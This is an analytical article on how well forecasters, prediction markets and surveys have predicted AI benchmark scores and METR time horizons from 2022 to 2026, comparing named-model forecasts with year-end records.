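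Another of Greenblatt's forecasts also fits METR's new measurements better than its old ones. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. He didn't mention Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, but starting from GPT-5's original 138 minutes, his rate gives about 215 minutes by that date. METR first measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, so the projection was about a quarter too low. On the new tasks, the same rate gives 334 minutes, and METR measured 320.

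### How much did the trend predict?

Wildeford concluded that GPT-5 "basically lands exactly where these trendlines say". He and Greenblatt had forecast a named model's result by reading a calendar trend at its expected release date, so they needed to know very little else about the model. Greenblatt's small deduction was partly specific to GPT-5, but the rest of his calculation would have been the same for any leading model due that August.

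If this works, anyone who knows when the next model will arrive can use a forecast for that date as a forecast for the model. But GPT-5 was a fairly weak test, because Wildeford's interval covers a factor of three, which is more than six months of progress at a four-month doubling time. GPT-5 could have been a couple of months ahead of or behind schedule and still have landed inside the interval.

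A forecaster who ignored the trend would have done about as well. xAI's Grok 4 held the record on METR's old tasks, with a horizon of 109 minutes. A guess that GPT-5 would only match it would have been too low by a factor of 1.27. Wildeford's forecast was too high by a factor of 1.26, and Greenblatt's was slightly better, off by a factor of 1.20.

GPT-5 also wasn't the best model on every test Wildeford looked at. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) claimed state-of-the-art performance in coding, but GPT-5 scored below Claude Opus 4.1 in Epoch AI's independent run of SWE-bench Verified. Grok 4 beat it on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, and it was level with the leading Gemini and Grok models on GPQA. GPT-5 did set new records on FrontierMath and METR's tasks. Extrapolating from past records would have worked for those two, but it probably would have overestimated GPT-5's scores on the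 tests where another model stayed ahead.

METR uses a similar approach in its safety evaluations. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it first checked whether the model fitted the historical trend, then extended the trend to judge how capable later models might be. METR estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and described this as on-trend, but the interval ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is well inside that interval, so the result is compatible with no improvement and is weak evidence about whether the trend held.

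### Betting on a debut score

Polymarket is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. Its market *Next OpenAI Model* opened in May 2026 with contracts on the Arena score that "the next model released by OpenAI" would have at noon Eastern Time on the day after its release. The score would come from the text leaderboard without style control, which is Arena's adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. If several variants appeared, the highest score would count. If no score appeared within seven days of the release, or OpenAI released nothing by the end of the year, every contract would resolve NO.

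Under a literal reading of those rules, one of the voice models that OpenAI released on 7 May could have counted as the "next model". Voice models would not be expected to appear on a text leaderboard, so the contracts would then all have resolved NO a week later, however capable OpenAI's next text model was. Commentary on Polymarket said that neither the voice models nor GPT-5.5 Instant, released on 5 May, qualified.

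Prices were erratic too. The contract for 1480 or more fell from 77% to 30% in a day on about $5,000 of trading, according to *Will the next model released by OpenAI debut at a score* on Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket. The market was only about a day old, so the 77% may have been little more than an opening price. Traders later priced 1470 or more at 85% and 1450 or more at 78%, which is impossible to justify because any score that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one. Barnett's two GPQA markets had the same problem. This time the whole market had attracted $106,360, but on 18 May Orrery showed only $4.49 of trading in the 1450 contract, so perhaps nobody was paying attention to its price.

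By July, Polymarket had a market with tighter rules. The model's displayed name had to contain "GPT", and the clock started when it first appeared on the leaderboard instead of on its release date. These are the prices on Orrery for that market on 10 July, beside those from Orrery's *Will OpenAI’s Astra model debut on the Arena Leaderboard at a score* and its companion pages for 1500 and 1510 on 14 August, about three weeks before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The last column is a fixed-date forecast from 24 July, from Orrery's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score of at least*:

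| Score of at least | Next GPT model | GPT-6 Astra | Any model by 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1450 | 95% | – | – |
| 1460 | 85% | – | – |
| 1470 | 76% | – | – |
| 1480 | 51% | – | – |
| 1490 | 16% | 70% | – |
| 1500 | 4% | 44% | – |
| 1510 | – | 19% | – |
| 1520 | 1% | – | 64% |
| 1530 | – | – | 35% |
| 1550 | – | – | 20% |

Traders gave the next GPT model a 1% chance of scoring 1520 or more, and a 64% chance that any model would do so by the end of the year. Some of these contracts had very little trading (Orrery listed $81.61 in the 1530 contract for any model), and the comparison assumes that both markets used the same version of the leaderboard. Still, thin trading alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The first market covered only OpenAI's next model, which was probably a few weeks away, while the second covered every laboratory's models for five months.

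Knowing which model was coming also mattered. The implied median was about 1480 for the next GPT model and about 1498 for Astra. Astra was a new flagship, while the July question about the next GPT model could have resolved on a minor update with "GPT" in its name. On Arena's scale, though, even a 40-point gap, from 1480 to 1520, means the stronger model would win only about 56% of votes between the two.

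The chance of no release by the deadline hardly lowers the prices for the next GPT model. Traders gave the contract with the lowest score threshold a 95% chance, so they must have thought a qualifying release was at least that likely.

Orrery had similar markets on Anthropic's models. On 18 August, before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, one gave the next Claude Opus model an 83% chance of debuting with a score of 1500 or more. On 28 July, another gave it a 47% chance of debuting with at least 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. That price had risen nine points in a day on $1,700 of trading.

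### The Mythos result

Polymarket's *Claude Mythos* market was larger, with 864 traders. It covered the debut score of the first of Anthropic's Mythos models to appear on Arena's coding leaderboard. The contracts for scores of 1520 and 1530 resolved YES and those for 1540 and 1550 resolved NO, so the model debuted with a score in the 1530s.

In June, Polymarket traders put the chance of a score of 1530 or more at 97% and the chance of 1540 or more at 3%. Traders may already have seen the score, so these odds may not be the excellent forecasts they appear to be. The market used the score at noon on the day after the model first appeared, which gave traders up to a day and a half to check the leaderboard before buying.

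Earlier prices are more informative. In the last daily move on Orrery's *Will the next Claude Mythos model added to the Arena Leaderboard debut*, the 1530 contract rose 36 points, from about 64% to 100%, and the 1520 contract rose 23 points, from about 77%. If the model's appearance on the leaderboard caused those jumps, 64% and 77% are close to the traders' last real forecasts. Both forecasts favored the correct outcome, but it would take dozens of similar markets to find out whether events priced at 64% happen 64% of the time.

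### Who leads on the day

Traders bet much more money on which company would be ahead. In June, Polymarket had $1.79 million of trading on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of the month, with YES at 85%. The Mythos contract for 1530 had $59,200, about a thirtieth as much.

Such a market has a fixed date but doesn't predict a score, because the contract pays the same whether Anthropic leads with 1505 or 1550. A trader who knows that Anthropic is ahead and that no rival is about to release anything can do well without predicting how good the next model will be.

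Small changes in wording matter here too. The rules in Orrery's *Will OpenAI have a #1 AI model by June 30* count a company that holds the top score "for any amount of time" before the deadline, so leading for an hour in May would be enough. Leading at some point before the deadline is at least as likely as leading on 30 June itself, and more likely if the lead changes often.

Polymarket's *Google Gemini Parlay*, which drew 536 traders, combined both kinds of question in one contract. It paid only if Google led the Arena leaderboard on 31 January 2026 and Gemini 3 scored at least 40% on both Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. A low price could have meant doubts about Gemini 3 or confidence in a rival, so nobody could recover either forecast from the price.

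### Which forecasts get a score

Of these models, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Mythos have both a forecast and a result. Greenblatt and Wildeford applied much the same trend to the same model, so their forecasts are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Barnett's markets add little, because traders couldn't agree on which model the markets were about.

These few cases were also easier than a typical forecast. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, six months before McAleese's post. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, so it probably already had the model when Greenblatt wrote. Both men were forecasting models that already existed and that other people could have measured, so their errors are a poor guide to how well anyone could forecast a model that hasn't begun training.

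People also choose whether to forecast. *gpt-4 prediction* gives no numbers for GPT-4 because its writer doubted that anyone could do so in a way that was "more than trivially informed", though specific predictions would have raised his standing among forecasters. Those who did publish were presumably more confident, and forecasters have more reason to revisit a prediction that went well. To his credit, McAleese lists his misses, including his prediction that GPT-4 would handle only text. Wildeford's article gives his forecast in a footnote, next to the result.

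Some named models are never released and can drop out of the record. The Manifold market *Will Claude 3.5 Opus have a higher Chat Arena Elo than GPT-5* was about a model that Anthropic never released, and the market's creator ruled that Claude Opus 4 couldn't take its place. Polymarket's rules would keep a withheld model such as GPT-6.1 Astra in the record as a NO, but that result wouldn't show how the model would have scored.

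Even a released model may go unmeasured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says METR may publish results some time after a release or skip a model entirely. Grok 4 held the record until GPT-5, but it never got an estimate on the new tasks in METR's January 2026 update.

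## Surveys and tournaments on the best score by a date

Hundreds of people have forecast the best score by a date, far more than have published a forecast for a named model. A fixed deadline lets an organiser collect many forecasts at once and score all of them, so the bad ones stay on the record. These forecasts may be wrong because people misjudged how fast AI was improving, whether a strong new model would be released in time, or whether anyone would run it on the benchmark.

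### MATH and MMLU in June 2023

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, began an early series of these forecasts in August 2021. He commissioned predictions of the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, using the forecasting platform Hypermind. For the first deadline, forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% on MATH, but the actual best was 50.3%. The best score on MMLU was 67.5%. Both scores were well outside the range the forecasters had thought likely.

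Steinhardt said that he had underestimated progress too. In July 2022, after an hour's discussion with his research group, he published his own forecasts for 30 June 2023. For MMLU, he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%. Google's Minerva did much better on science and mathematics, which make up a third of MMLU's subjects. A model with the strengths of both would score about 74.2%.
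2. The record had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. He expected three-quarters of that pace, which would add 10.8 points in a year and take 74.2% to 85%.
3. Adding up the specific improvements he could foresee gave only 79.2%. He leaned towards 83%.
4. Six language models had set broad records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. In that case, he expected the record to stay between 67.5% and 74.2%.

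The last step lowered his median to 82% and put his 18th percentile at 74%. He weighted a year with a new model against a year without one, much as in the worked example with model M. Those weights depend heavily on the length of the forecast. If the deadline had been six months away, the same rate would have given a 43% chance of no new model.

For MATH, he also considered whether anyone would work on the benchmark. He expected about 1.1 papers a year aimed at mathematics, which implied a 33% chance of none. If those papers were independent of new language models, the chance of getting neither would be about 6%. He put the chance of no significant progress at 12%, partly because math papers and new language models are probably correlated. He also thought the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH, or might not use the methods that had worked for Minerva.

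| Benchmark | Hypermind median, July 2022 | Metaculus median, July 2022 | Steinhardt's median | Record on 30 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 74% | 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | Close to 82% | 82% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt's forecast was 3.4 points too high on MATH and 4.4 points too low on MMLU, and both results were well inside his distributions. In his review the next summer, he rated Metaculus slightly above himself. He rated Hypermind last because the MMLU record was again far outside its forecasters' range.

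Two good forecasts aren't much evidence, and both of these depended on the release of GPT-4. It set the MMLU record, and OpenAI set the MATH record by fine-tuning it. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 in July 2023 instead of March, both of Steinhardt's medians would probably have been too high.

In his review, he also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He attributed about 11 points of the MATH gain to GPT-4 being larger, better trained and trained on more data than Minerva, and about 8 more to fine-tuning it on step-by-step solutions. He had listed most of these sources in advance, but had forgotten that a larger model would also get more training data.

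The MATH result depended on the question's rules as well. The OpenAI paper that set the record also described a better way to choose among many answers. This method added about 10 points, but it used training data that the question didn't allow. If it had counted, the record would have been around 80%, and Steinhardt's forecast would have been too low instead of too high. By August, other researchers had reached 84.3% by letting GPT-4 write and run programs.

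Metaculus' forecast on MMLU kept improving until it was almost exact. The last median for *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, and the result was 86.4%. But GPT-4's score had been public for more than three months by the deadline, so the final forecasters presumably only had to judge whether anyone would beat it.

Steinhardt also compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting on general subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites his work as evidence that machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. His evidence for this was indirect. The tournament he used had questions about 2024 and 2030, not 2023, so he judged its forecasts against newer ones from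 Metaculus.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

That tournament's results came two years later. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The tournament rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

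The AI forecasts were too low. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what happened, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long articles | 43.5% | 20.1% |
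| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average of the four | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These probabilities are most naturally read as the chances of a score at least as high as the one reached. On that reading, a forecaster whose median was exactly right would have given 50%, so the experts did quite well on QuALITY. The superforecasters were far off on every question.

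At least some of the superforecasters' error was about how well models already scored. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva had just raised the record from about 7% to 50%, so they gave only a 5% chance to a gain of more than five points over the next two years. Steinhardt attributed the low forecast to their having missed Minerva's result. They raised their forecasts considerably in later stages, but the forecasts were still too low.

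Most of them also couldn't have known how close the next release was. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the model that would beat the MMLU record by about 11 points already existed when the tournament closed. One participant later explained that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he'd learned GPT-4's result months before the public.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not outperform an algorithm that always predicted no change, or one that continued the current trend. This comparison is a poor guide to benchmark forecasting because many of the questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, whereas predicting no change on MATH and MMLU would have been badly wrong. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard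 deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and this result is more likely to apply to benchmarks.

### AI Digest's survey for the end of 2025

AI Digest collected a larger set of benchmark forecasts from 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, reported in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). Most had heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. The respondents tended to expect fast progress, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

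| Benchmark | Starting score given | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

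This is a much better record than the one from 2022. The medians beat a forecast of no change by a wide margin on every benchmark. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and 127 to 149 people did so for each benchmark. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of those ranges contained the result. Five results are too few to call the crowd well calibrated, because respondents tend to be wrong about the same benchmarks, but these ranges show no sign of the extreme overconfidence seen on Hypermind.

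The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, partly because AI Digest gave people the wrong starting point. The survey put the record at 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured o1 at 45%, as Binksmith and colleagues discovered later. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which would have given 72% from the correct starting point and halved the error. The rest of the error seems to come from misjudging progress and how developers would behave. Many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test because such scores would attract scrutiny.

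On SWE-bench Verified, people who answered after o3's announcement started from too high a score. o3's 71.7% was the best of five attempts, which the survey's rules didn't allow, and the best eligible score that December was about 62%. The median forecast of 88% was 16 points above o3's score. The same gain from 62% would give 78%, only three points below the result.

Respondents also argued that scores tend to rise quickly towards the ceiling once they enter the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI found that the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the tasks. A single system would therefore have needed to solve slightly more tasks than those models had solved together to reach the median forecast.

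The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped with the survey, made a similar mistake in its scenario *AI 2027*, which predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives the best actual score as 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and calls progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow.

Other forecasters had come close on the question of when the record would reach a given level. In Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), 11 people had a median forecast of 2 August 2025, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2025 to May 2026. The question resolved at 12 June 2025, seven weeks before the median. That is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's resolution, which put the record at 74.5% with a model that Anthropic released in August. Metaculus' date fits the 75% from the agent TRAE, so the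 AI Futures Project presumably didn't count that result.

The median OSWorld forecast's error doubled from 6.3 to 12.6 points when Epoch AI corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after the year had ended. An update in July of that year also altered most of the benchmark's tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks use live web data, so some of the rise from 24.5% may come from changes in the test.

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath look excellent, but the survey used only five of RE-Bench's seven tasks to resolve that question. A few people predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated ceilings for its tasks. Epoch AI suspects that they hadn't considered the ceiling.

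### Before and after o3

The FrontierMath median of 40% was right largely because it pooled forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, in the middle of the survey. The announcement raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30 points below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 points above it afterwards.

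AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people who forecast before o3 and 275 who forecast after it. With a different mix of these two groups, the "forecast of the crowd" could have been anywhere from about 10% to about 50%.

Metaculus' own FrontierMath forecasts moved even further. The early figure comes from its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, a page of questions copied from AI Digest's survey. The later one, from February 2025, comes from its *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024).

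| Forecasters | Median before o3 | Median after o3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest's respondents | About 10% | About 50% | 40.7% |
| Metaculus | 14% (5 people) | 65.7% (15 people) | 40.7% |

The exact date of Metaculus' 14% forecast isn't certain, but it was surely before OpenAI announced o3's score, since nobody would forecast a year-end record below a score already announced. AI Digest's respondents did better after the announcement than before it. On Metaculus, the announcement moved the forecast from 27 points too low to 25 points too high.

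A jump like o3's is strong evidence about the current level but weak evidence about the future pace. Steinhardt faced the same problem in 2022, after Minerva's jump on MATH. If scores had kept rising at their recent pace, the record would have reached 85% by June 2023. He assumed progress would be 60% as fast and forecast 71%, and the actual record was 69.6%. On FrontierMath, many forecasters seem to have raised their estimates of the pace too because of o3's jump. Epoch AI's writer made the same mistake. In May 2025, he expected the record to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and he later concluded that he had given o3's result too much weight.

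SWE-bench Verified looks like another example, but the evidence is poor. In the group of questions copied from AI Digest, five people on Metaculus had a median of 79.8% for the end of 2025. In a separate group run by Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, which was open from 9 to 17 February 2025, ten people on Metaculus had a median of 94.2%. o3 may not explain the 14-point difference, because the lower figure may date from 21 December 2024, the day after OpenAI announced o3, or from as late as November 2025, when forecasters had seen nearly a year of results. The two groups were also made up of different people, and those who join a student forecasting group on AI safety might have expected faster progress even without o3.

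The Harvard group was far too confident. The middle half of its forecast ran from 90.5% to 96.9%, but the result was 80.9%. That fell within the middle half of the other group's forecast, which ran from 74.5% to 85.4%. By October, traders on Manifold were giving a 59% chance to a score between 75% and 85%.

The survey's leaderboard also shows the advantage of waiting. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finished 41st overall and 8th among those who forecast before o3. The top 40 therefore included 7 of the 138 early forecasters (5%) and 33 of the 275 later ones (12%). A ranking that combines the two groups partly reflects who submitted forecasts in January.

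### A benchmark that few people still ran

Progress can also continue while the record score stays the same. In February 2022, Metaculus opened *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*, a question Lifland had written about QuALITY, the reading test from the persuasion tournament. The final median forecast from 36 forecasters was 80.6 for 1 January 2025. The question resolved at 69.7, just below the middle half of the forecast, which ran from 71.4 to 89.3.

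The SAT-style score subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer, so guessing among four options earns nothing on average. A score of 69.7 means 77.3% of answers were correct, and a score of 80.6 would have required about 85%. The people who took the test scored 85.4, so a higher score was possible on these questions.

NYU MLL, a research group at New York University, keeps the official leaderboard. A system using GPT-4 and the retrieval method RAPTOR scored 69.3 in June 2023. In September 2024, the company Powerdrill scored 69.7 using GPT-4o and RAPTOR. The record therefore rose by 0.4 points in 15 months, while scores on other tests rose quickly.

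The most likely explanation is that hardly anyone was still submitting strong systems. OpenAI had announced o1 the same month, and nothing built on it took first place before the deadline. QuALITY's articles average about 5,000 tokens, short enough for GPT-4o to read in full, so someone with a few free hours could probably have raised the record. Using a better model with RAPTOR might not have helped much, because RAPTOR gives the model only selected parts and summaries of an article.

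Forecasters had time to correct this. On 21 December 2024, with eleven days left, the Metaculus median was still 78.9, more than nine points above the top score on the leaderboard, and the median then rose further. Some of those forecasts were probably old ones that nobody had updated. A forecaster who checked the leaderboard that week would have needed a reason to expect someone to submit a much better system soon.

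The QuALITY forecasts in the persuasion tournament had been too low, so it is hard to attribute the error in the Metaculus forecasts to a general tendency to expect too much of AI.

The Metaculus forecasters seem to have assumed that someone would run the best models on QuALITY, but apparently nobody did. Cybench scores did come out, although AI Digest's respondents had worried that companies would not publish them. Before forecasting a record, it helps to check when it was last broken and whether developers mention the benchmark when they launch a model. SWE-bench Verified was a safe choice for 2025 by this standard, since Anthropic often put it first in its announcements.

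### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of the year. This is a stricter version of METR's usual measure, which uses 50%. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

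In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That was already above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left until the forecast date.

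The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's trend since 2019. That trend would raise the 80% horizon from 1.5 hours to about 3.7 hours by the end of December, while METR's faster trend since 2024 would raise it to about 11 hours. Both trends come from 50% horizons, so these projections assume that 80% horizons grow at the same rate. The experts seem to have based their forecast on the trend since 2019 or expected a slowdown.

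However, even the faster trend gives only about 1.7 hours for 8 May, not 3.1 hours. The record doubled in one step because METR finished testing one model, and METR's results can come some time after a model is built. An organiser who uses a measure like this may be asking people to forecast a record that somebody has already beaten privately.

Superforecasters were no longer the cautious ones. Their median year for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2028, against 2030 for the experts.

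Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey, made the same kind of error about the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record in January 2026 at nearly five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15, because recent progress might have been faster. By early March, she already considered that forecast "clearly too conservative", as she recalls in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

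AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, with entries closing on 25 January. The results won't be known until the year is over, but Manifold has markets on some of the same questions. In April, prices in one of them, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026*, implied a median of about 174, four points above the value for the end of December on Epoch AI's later trend line. A question about an index is less likely to have QuALITY's problem, because developers would have to neglect many benchmarks at once. But Epoch AI can revise the index, in which case the market's rules let the resolver adjust the scores to keep them comparable.

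Another survey question is about METR's doubling time, as fitted to the leading models on 31 December. In March, the odds in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* implied a median of just under four months, much shorter than the institute's panel assumed a few weeks later. Traders gave only a 5% chance to a doubling time of more than seven months.

A doubling time depends less on any single release than a record does, but METR still has to be able to measure the newest models. Cotra's 80th percentile for 2026 was a horizon too long for METR to estimate accurately. If horizons do get that long, the fitted doubling time could depend heavily on how METR treats the models its tasks can no longer measure.

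## Successor scores and year-end records compared, 2023 to 2026

GPT-4, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra all came out within about five months of a date for which the record is known. The table compares each model's score with the record on that date. It also compares GPT-5's score with the record at the end of 2024, because Lifland's template offered GPT-5 as an alternative to GPT-4.5. Developers reported most of these scores themselves.

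| Test | Named model's score | Record by the date | Model minus record |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-4: 86.4% | 30 June 2023: 86.4% | 0 |
| MATH | GPT-4, fine-tuned: 69.6% | 30 June 2023: 69.6% | 0 |
| GPQA | GPT-4.5: 71.4% | End of 2024: 87.7% | −16.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4.5: 38.0% | End of 2024: 71.7% (62.2% without o3) | −33.7 (−24.2) |
| GPQA | GPT-5 Pro: 88.4% | End of 2024: 87.7% | +0.7 |
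| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5: about 75% | End of 2024: 71.7% (62.2% without o3) | +3 (+13) |
| GPQA | GPT-5 Pro: 88.4% | 11 December 2025: 93.8% | −5.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5: about 75% | End of 2025: 80.9% | −6 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-5: 150.0 | End of 2025: 154.7 | −4.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | GPT-6 Astra: 57.2% | September 2026: 65.0% | −7.8 |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6 Astra: 59.3% | 17 November 2026: about 64.5% | −5.2 |

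### 2023: GPT-4 held both records

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU when it came out in March 2023, and no model had beaten that by 30 June, so a perfect forecast of GPT-4's score would also have been a perfect forecast of the record on that date. This match depended on GPT-4 keeping its lead for the 15 weeks between its release and the deadline. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the company's capabilities index for roughly a year, longer than any model since.

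The MATH record also belonged to GPT-4, in a fine-tuned version, but forecasters still overestimated it. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the last median was 76.3%. The result was 69.6%, below the middle half of the forecast, which ran from 70.7% to 79.5%. Forecasters may have expected the question to count OpenAI's better method of choosing among answers, which the rules excluded.

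Lifland's six-month rule could have given the two MATH questions different answers, even though both relied on GPT-4. The named-model question would have closed in mid-September 2023, six months after GPT-4's release. By then, researchers had reached 84.3% by letting GPT-4 write and run programs. If the rules had allowed that method, the successor's score would have been almost 15 points above the June record.

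### The Harvard series on 2024

Harvard's AI Safety Student Team asked about several of the benchmarks in Lifland's template, so its series is a natural test of his "pretty similar" remark. The team's Metaculus questions on these benchmarks opened on 24 March 2024 and closed on 31 December. The questions carried no prize money, according to Metaculus, and each drew 13 to 31 forecasters. The invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How capable will top AI models be in 2025?*, also asked for forecasts of AI agents' ability to replicate themselves, the subject of Anthropic's tasks in the template.

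| Benchmark | Best score in Lifland's template | Last median forecast | Result | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 60% | 87.6% | 87.7% | 31 |
| WebArena | 14% | 58.3% | 57.1% | 13 |
| GAIA | 24% | 65% | 65.12% | 19 |
| SWE-bench, unassisted | 13.86% | 30.9% | 29.38% | 25 |
| InterCode | 48.5% | 71.3% | Ambiguous | 13 |

The last medians were very close to the results, but forecasters could already look up the record by then, as with MMLU in 2023. In Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the WebArena benchmark before 2025?* (2024), the forecast's lower quartile was 57.03%, just below the final record of 57.1%. Similarly, the SWE-bench forecast had a lower quartile of 29.44%, and the result was 29.38%.

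An earlier forecast for GPQA was much less accurate. Metaculus' *In the following years, what will be the highest LLM scores* asked about several years, and at one point its first median, apparently for 2024, was 80.5%, with the middle half of the forecast between 78.5% and 83.3%. The low end is just above o1's score of about 78%, so the forecast probably dates from between o1's announcement in September and o3's on 20 December. Forecasters expected a small improvement on o1 before the new year, but o3 scored almost ten points higher than o1.

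The next median in that group was 87.5%, apparently for the end of 2025. If that date is right, o3 reached the expected level a year early. A later version of the same forecast, listed beside romeodean's resolved question, put the 2025 record at 92.8%.

The SWE-bench forecasts seem to have been good for longer. Metaculus' baseline score averages a forecast's quality over the time a question is open, and a forecast spread evenly over the possible range gets zero. According to Metaculus, the SWE-bench forecast got 59.1 and the WebArena forecast got 47.9. The last eleven days made up only about 4% of the time these questions were open, so good forecasts in those days could hardly account for scores that high. But the scores also depend on the range the question writer allowed, and a wide one raises the score of any sensible forecast.

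romeodean (2024) resolved the question *What will be the best score on the InterCode (Bash) benchmark* as ambiguous, probably because nobody had published a result that settled it. The last median forecast was 71.3%, almost 23 points above the best score in Lifland's template.

WebArena's record quadrupled from the figure in Lifland's template, and GAIA's rose by more than 40 points. Reasoning models don't obviously explain those gains. OpenAI announced o3's scores on GPQA and SWE-bench Verified, while the record on the full SWE-bench stayed below 30%, less than half of o3's score on the easier Verified set. On tests where a system has to browse websites or edit code, better agent software around existing models may well have raised scores more than reasoning models did.

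### GPT-4.5 against the 2024 records

GPT-4.5 came out eight weeks after the end-of-2024 deadline. Its GPQA score of 71.4% was 16 points below the record. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 38.0%, 34 points below the score OpenAI had announced for o3 and 24 points below the best eligible system, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The eight-week delay contributed almost nothing to this. If OpenAI had released the same GPT-4.5 model in mid-December, it would have been eligible for the 2024 record but would not have changed it. o3's scores would also have been the same if GPT-4.5 had never existed.

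GPT-4.5 fell short because OpenAI's highest scores came from its separate line of reasoning models. GPT-4.5 had more data and compute behind it, which OpenAI credits with giving it broader knowledge, but GPQA's science questions and SWE-bench's software faults both reward working through a problem in steps. The launch table for GPT-4.5 makes the difference clear by including o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025:

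| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| MMMLU, MMLU's subjects in many languages | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond, paid freelance programming jobs | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

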